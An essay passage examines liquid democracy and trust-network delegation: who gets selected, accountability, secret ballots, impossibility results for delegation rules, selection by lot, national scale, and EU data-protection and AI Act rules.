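Liquid democracy counts every citizen's vote once, even when a delegate casts it. Becoming a representative is also easier than under elections, because a person needs only one follower, while election campaigns are expensive and rising through a party takes years. Voorbergen points out that poor and less educated people are less well represented under elections.

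Even when everyone has an equal vote, people do not have an equal chance of being chosen. A full-time carer or a recent immigrant may know few people, and someone with no incoming links will never reach a council made up of the people with the highest PageRank scores. This matters less in a system that only adjusts voting weights, because a person without links can still vote. Elections also disadvantage people with few contacts, but candidates can at least campaign among strangers, whereas selection through existing friendships favours people for contacts they made for other reasons.

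Some delegations are also less voluntary than others. In *Liquid Democracy and the Problem of Authority*, Roumeas and Mikhaylovskaya name strategic delegation, unequal accumulation of votes and hierarchical pressure as threats to legitimacy. If a manager asks staff to delegate their votes to the manager, each vote still counts once, but the number of votes the manager holds no longer shows how many people trust the manager.

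### Accountability

An elected member usually keeps their seat until the next election, while a delegate can lose their votes at any time. Brubach and colleagues quote a *Der Spiegel* report that this happened to Martin Haase, the German Pirate Party's best-known super-voter. In 2010 many members delegated their votes to Haase because they expected him to support a basic income, but he passed the votes to another member, who voted against it. About 50 people then withdrew their delegations. Haase later approved a revised motion, and his support grew again.

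The withdrawals may have influenced Haase, but they came too late for the original vote. They were possible only because members could see what had happened to their votes. Valsangiacomo (2021) argues in *Political Representation in Liquid Democracy* that citizens have a right to see the whole chain of delegation, but that repeatedly monitoring a long chain is too much work.

Valsangiacomo therefore wants citizens to put most of their effort into choosing well. She draws on the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who distinguishes representatives who behave well because voters can punish them from those who would do so anyway. On this view, voters should look for the second kind and withdraw their delegation only for serious misconduct. This also answers the worry that delegates will follow the mood of the day, since delegates of this kind don't change how they act just because they could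 be dismissed.

The argument depends on citizens choosing delegates well. In Berinsky and colleagues' quiz experiments, delegates were only slightly more accurate than people picked at random, and character is probably harder to judge than knowledge of films or flags. Citizens would need to rely on withdrawing their votes from delegates more than Valsangiacomo hopes. Software could help by sending each citizen a regular summary of how their delegate used their vote.

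Instant withdrawal is hard to combine with a council of fixed size. If the algorithm runs again whenever a link changes, members could lose their seats in the middle of a debate. Running it once a year would avoid this, but members would then be as secure between runs as elected politicians are between elections.

### Secrecy

Followers can't judge a delegate whose votes they can't see, but a secret ballot protects voters from employers, relatives and vote buyers. LiquidFeedback's developers argue that a voting system can't be electronic, verifiable and anonymous all at once. Paper ballots are verifiable and anonymous, while LiquidFeedback is electronic and verifiable, so its ballots are open. Voorbergen reports that the developers give open ballots as the main reason the platform might not suit government.

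Many cryptographers would dispute that all three are impossible together. Some electronic systems let voters confirm that the count included their encrypted ballot without revealing its contents, but most citizens would have to trust the mathematics. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* proposes hiding delegations only until the count, which doesn't give lasting secrecy.

Voorbergen suggests a compromise in which citizens can see only the votes of people they have delegated to. A vote buyer could get around this by delegating to the seller and checking the seller's ballot. Publishing only the ballots of delegates with more than, say, 1,000 votes would be safer. These delegates would be treated like members of parliament, whose votes are usually public, and everyone else would have a secret ballot, like ordinary voters. But people who delegate to a friend with fewer votes couldn't check how the friend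 voted.

Voting at home creates a further problem because someone may be watching. In *Technologizing Democracy or Democratizing Technology*, Ford cites a case of postal ballot fraud in North Carolina and warns that attackers could do the same on a much larger scale online. A state could require citizens to set their links in a polling booth, but then they could no longer withdraw a delegation immediately.

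### Explanation

Citizens may want to know what happened to their vote, and why the algorithm gave someone a seat. In LiquidFeedback, each person names one delegate, so a vote follows a single path and is easy to trace. Dynamically distributed democracy splits votes, but software could still report how much of a citizen's vote each trusted person received and which side those shares supported.

Explaining why someone got a seat is harder. A PageRank score depends on the links of people the citizen has never met, so checking it requires the whole network. Publishing every link would sacrifice everyone's privacy and still might not be enough in Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled there in 2009, in a case about voting machines, that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge.

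Brubach and colleagues prove that no delegation system can meet some reasonable demands all at once. One is the right to delegate, which requires the system to use a citizen's delegation whenever a chain of approved people leads from that citizen to someone who votes. This conflicts with any cap on voting weight, because if everyone wants to delegate to the same person, a cap must stop somebody.

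Another of their proofs involves three people. Ben votes yes and Dan votes no. Ana approves of both as delegates and has no preference between them, so her vote decides the result. The designer wants Ana to be able to delegate, wants to show her a single path for her vote, and doesn't want the software to decide the outcome arbitrarily. A system without random choices can't meet all three requirements.

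| What the designer gives up | What happens to Ana's vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A single path | Ben and Dan get half each | A tie, 1.5 to 1.5 |
| The right to delegate | Ana has to vote herself or lose her vote | Ana decides, or a tie, 1 to 1 |
| No arbitrary decisions | Ben gets it because his name comes first | Yes wins, 2 to 1 |
| No random choices | A coin toss decides who gets it | Either side wins, 2 to 1 |

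Alphabetical order gives the same result every time, but it has nothing to do with what Ana wants. In a close national vote, millions of such choices could decide the outcome.

Ana could avoid the problem by ranking her delegates, but then a person's own vote and the votes entrusted to them can go to different people. Suppose Ana's first choice is Ben, Ben's is Cara and Cara's is Ana, and each has a second choice who votes. If the system always sends people's own votes to their first choice, at least one of the three must pass the votes they receive to someone other than their first choice, or no votes would leave the circle.

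The table shows how well four existing rules meet these demands. The last column shows whether the result is predictable, meaning that a side never loses votes when someone switches to a delegate who supports it.

| Rule | Limits large delegates | Right to delegate | Single path | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiquidFeedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shortest path to someone who votes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
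| GreedyCap | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gölz and colleagues' choice among approved delegates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The surprising failure in the last row can happen with only five people. Ben votes "yes" and Cara votes "no". Finn delegates to Eve, who then has two votes. Eve approves of both Ben and Cara, so those votes go to whichever has fewer. Ana starts by delegating to Ben. Ben then has two votes and Cara has one, so Eve's votes go to Cara, and "no" wins 3 to 2.

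Ana now decides that no is the better choice and switches to Cara. Before Eve's votes are assigned, Cara has two votes and Ben has one, so Eve's votes go to Ben and yes wins by 3 to 2. Ana's switch has caused her new side to lose. Brubach and colleagues give a similar example with seven people. The method that spreads votes the most among delegates can therefore be hard to defend to the citizens who use it.

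### Selection by lot

A lottery avoids many of these difficulties. It needs no data about who trusts whom, and anyone can understand a public draw. It also gives everyone the same known chance of being chosen. If Germany, with about 60 million eligible voters, drew 535 people, each voter's chance would be about 1 in 112,000. Even with a new draw every year for 60 years, a voter's chance of ever being chosen would be only about 1 in 1,900.

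These odds are also a weakness. Ford points out that people who take part in deliberation understand the issues better and feel heard, but a lottery gives these benefits to very few. Low and colleagues add that citizens' assemblies are slow and expensive. Unless service is compulsory, many people will decline, and those who accept may differ from those who don't.

A lottery does worse than declared delegation on consent and accountability, because citizens neither authorise the members nor have the power to dismiss them. It is also not designed to select people whom others trust or who know the subject. A lottery's claim to legitimacy rests on equal treatment, while delegation's rests on choice. Software that infers links provides neither, because it gives people unequal chances of selection without asking citizens whom they want.

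For selecting information, Ford suggests combining random sampling with delegation. Only a small random sample would have votes at first, but its members could delegate all or part of their votes to people outside the sample who know a subject. The sample would keep the mix of views representative while delegation added knowledge. Using this method for legislation would not require a national trust network, because only a few hundred people would name delegates. But those few hundred would still have to recognise expertise, and Ford doubts that ordinary citizens or politicians can reliably tell experts from charlatans.

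### From thousands of users to millions

The Pirate Party's platform, Google Votes and the average blockchain organisation in Hall's data each had about 14,000 or 15,000 people. Germany's electorate is roughly 4,000 times as large. None of these systems made laws for a country. Voorbergen writes that the Pirate Party's board often refused to accept the platform's results, which probably contributed to its decline.

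Size also changes what delegation means. Voorbergen argues that in a small group, delegating is like watching a friend's hand and raising your own when the friend does. Everyone can follow the discussion, so the system is a form of direct democracy. In a large country, most people can't take part in the discussion, so delegates have to represent them and be able to deliberate with one another. If even 1% of Germany's voters took part, there would be 600,000 participants. A national system would therefore need some way to decide who may speak, and would again face the problem of choosing a small body.

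Decisions also have to fit together. If citizens choose different delegates for taxes and for health care, one group may cut revenue while another increases spending. Valsangiacomo reports that Blum and Zuber expect parties to no longer be needed for coordination, but disagrees and expects parties to keep informing voters and watching one another. A state could require delegates to vote on the budget as a whole.

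A state would need at least four other things before it could use a trust network for binding decisions:

- **A verified register.** This keeps out fake accounts, but a register that missed 1% of Germany's voters would leave out 600,000 people, enough for about five seats in a parliament of 535.
- **A route for people who are offline or isolated.** They would need to be able to vote or name a delegate on paper. Some people have nobody to name, and the state could reserve seats for them in proportion to their number and fill those seats by lot. It should also publish how many votes never reached anyone.
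- **An appeals process.** Citizens must be able to challenge a false link, a stolen account or a mistake in the count. Officials could count the votes with and without the disputed link, and delay the decision only if the result changed. This is harder for a council, because changing one seat can affect who gets the others.
- **An independent operator.** Ford notes that most platforms rely on one central server, so somebody who controls it could change the result unnoticed. Ford's example is Italy's Five Star Movement, whose platform was designed and run by a father and son.

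### Data protection and AI law in the European Union

A list of whom people trust on immigration or taxes reveals much about their politics. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains suitable safeguards.

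In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that the prohibition also covers sensitive information that someone could deduce from other data. The case concerned the names of officials' partners, which can reveal sexual orientation. The same reasoning should apply to software that works out political opinions from replies and follows.

Declared links fit the exception for consent better, though not perfectly. Under the regulation, consent is doubtful when a public authority has much more power than the person it asks. A link also reveals something about the person at the other end. A government would probably need a specific law even for a voluntary network.

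The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Tools that voters never encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign, are exempt. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

These rules do not apply yet. An amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Since February 2025, however, AI systems have been banned from using biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer an individual's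 political opinions.

It is unclear how much of a trust network the high-risk rules would cover. Software that only passes votes along declared links follows fixed instructions, so it may not count as AI under the Act. A language model that votes on citizens' behalf would clearly count, but the Act refers to elections and referendums, and an online vote on an ordinary bill may be neither.
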